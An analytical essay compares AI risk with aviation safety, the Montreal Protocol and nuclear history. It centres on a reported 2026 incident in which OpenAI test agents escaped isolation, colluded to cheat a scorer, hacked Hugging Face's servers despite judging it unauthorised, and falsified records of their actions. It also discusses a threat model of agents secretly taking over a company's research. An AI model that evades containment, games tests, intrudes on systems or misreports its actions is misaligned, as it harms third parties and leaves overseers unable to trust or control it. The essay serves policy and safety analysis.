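Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, or by more than 7% a year. Catastrophe is not inevitable if a hazard keeps falling at a constant percentage rate, but total risk also depends on how many times people are exposed to the hazard. The number of passengers grew roughly tenfold over the same period, so expected deaths fell by only about three quarters. For the total risk from AI to fall, companies would likewise need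 to reduce the risk of each deployment faster than they increase the number of deployments.

Better engines and navigation also contributed, so near-miss reports explain only part of the improvement. It also helps that society survives a crash, aircraft carry recorders, and investigators work independently of both the airlines and the regulator. Even so, one disaster is not always enough to prevent a second. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, the American regulator estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

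### The ozone layer

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before they had full proof that CFCs were damaging it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland hypothesized that these gases destroy ozone. In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed a convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists did not announce the strongest evidence that CFCs caused the hole until a few weeks later.

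The Montreal Protocol is the best historical precedent for acting early, but it took thirteen years to get from the hypothesis that certain gases could destroy ozone to a binding treaty, and by then the ozone hole had frightened the public. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. The damage was also gradual, so a long delay was survivable. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

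The treaty's design is useful to people on both sides of the AI dispute. It required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments tightened its limits from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. They could therefore begin with a measure that suited the evidence they had and strengthen it as the evidence improved, without negotiating a new treaty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR produced with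 the research group Redwood Research.

The trouble came mostly from tasks the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents gained access to the internet, broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

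OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. An agent left a message for other agents during training on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired the service, which happened to erase the messages, and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

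Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and were taking control of a group of research computers when an alarm went off on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

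OpenAI's response before the attack resembled NASA's before Challenger, though it spanned two months instead of five years. Staff treated a warning about the agents' behaviour as a technical fault, fixed the fault and carried on. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

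### What investigators could not settle

METR concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about an automatic scorer. It found that they already had a general method of working out the test's answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI says that the extra effort did not improve their scores. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported this explanation in July, along with the view of a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

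Investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mainly trying to fool the scorer. But people would have read the same records, so a false entry could have misled them too.

The investigation was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week of the attack. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own network and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except in cases it notes. METR acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting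 outsiders in.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as America's transport accident investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent inquiries, which could take weeks or months, into the root causes of such incidents. An aircraft manufacturer can't choose which week of a plane's history investigators may examine, which is one reason the industry has learned so much from crashes.

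### Poor security or a larger danger

Other companies had such incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's similar cases from May became public only in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

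The critics in Breakthrough Journal would attribute such incidents to unusual test conditions, and some of OpenAI's findings support that explanation. When OpenAI restored two of the safeguards in customers' versions, the usual instructions and the software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell by a factor of more than 100.

That is a large reduction, but a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven. One agent found a way into Hugging Face and hundreds then followed it, so a few might have been enough. But a few agents might also never have found one another. OpenAI's test measured the tendency to attack, not what a small group could achieve.

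Poor security also does not explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation would have contained the agents without correcting what they had learned.

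It is much less clear what we can infer from the attack about a takeover. Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this operation could then recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company's research.

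The 50% figure is an impression extrapolated from a single jump. One shared channel, which engineers can close, may have contributed a lot to that jump. The agents were also pursuing a test score, not power. Cotra's narrower point is more convincing. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool investigators. The attack is therefore good evidence that training can produce agents that cooperate against their developer's wishes.

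### What the companies did

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and did not treat it as a success. It paused some of its training in August and moved staff to security and alignment work. Staff who respond to the most severe kind of alarm must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule corrects the mistake of early July, when staff restarted the tests before they understood what had happened.

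The new precautions did not prevent another incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked those repairs.

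OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably cost it a good deal of revenue. Amodei's call for a slower pace and the employees' July letter show that people inside the industry noticed the danger. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only eight days after publishing its report on the attack, and its training pauses lasted only weeks.

### What governments did

The White House Accord of 29 September relies on companies to police themselves. At the follow-up meeting in December, the companies agreed to announce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as CNA reported, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. These promises are directly relevant to the July attack, but nobody can enforce them. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that neither the accord nor any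 American federal law requires companies to notify regulators of incidents.

In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Delo notes that the force is not a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have caused it.

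Members of Congress quickly proposed a response, but Congress has not enacted one. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections.

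The elections changed the prospects for AI legislation. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats won both houses. By 4 December, members had proposed three serious bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

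Trump could veto any of them. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

America and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

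The AI channel resembles the hotline that the US and Soviet governments set up eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests soon afterwards. That near miss therefore led to better communication and one real limit, but the two countries' combined arsenals still more than doubled by 1986. The AI channel also depends on companies telling their governments what has happened.

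### Were governments indifferent?

In his 2024 argument for waiting, Ball assumed that governments would not stay indifferent for 6 to 18 months while models became dangerous. He was right that they would notice. Within five months of OpenAI's disclosure, the White House had an accord and a task force, two rival powers had agreed on a channel, and Congress had several serious bills.

But none of this gave an American official a new legal power to stop a dangerous training run. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it more than doubled between the disclosure on 21 July and the publication of the third bill in early December. Ball's longer period runs until January 2028, so Congress may yet prove him right. The record so far suggests that a frightening incident that kills nobody draws attention within days and leads to voluntary measures within months, but that binding measures take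 longer. A deadly incident might speed this up, as Covid did, but the law would then come only after people had died.

Events have also counted against the opposite claim, that no warning would come. The July attack was public, and the company responsible called it a warning. Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay more carefully predicted that warning signs would appear but would not convince everyone that it was time to act, and this has fitted events well. Amodei and Trump both knew about the attack, but Amodei asked for a slower pace and Trump promised never to stifle growth.

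Even OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Cotra doubts there will be another warning this clear before it is too late, because later agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find. If she is right, a drop in reported incidents next year could mean that systems are safer or that incidents are better hidden.

### When the first disaster may be the last

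According to an argument on LessWrong, politicians who understood the danger of AI would have a selfish reason to act before a disaster, as they do when a rival prepares for war. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including the people in power, and smaller ones might not come first. Many people assume instead that governments will restrain AI only after it kills a large number of people, as nuclear regulators tightened their rules after Chernobyl. On this argument, that comparison is wrong because most politicians could wait for a disaster like Chernobyl, which was unlikely to kill them. The argument also includes the example of nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

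The nuclear example supports the claim that leaders can understand how dangerous a technology is, but not the hope that this will make them hold back. American leaders understood what the bomb could do and built it, partly because they feared Germany would build one first. In 1946 America and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on inspections or on who should disarm first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Leaders who believe that AI could kill them may likewise decide that a rival's AI is the greatest danger.

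Politicians also have to believe the warning. VOA reports that at a summit in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". A politician who thinks this has no more reason to fear for his life than politicians had before Chernobyl.

If humanity cannot recover from the first disaster, it can learn only from smaller incidents and near misses, many of which will happen inside laboratories. Lieu's bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only if the incidents happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.
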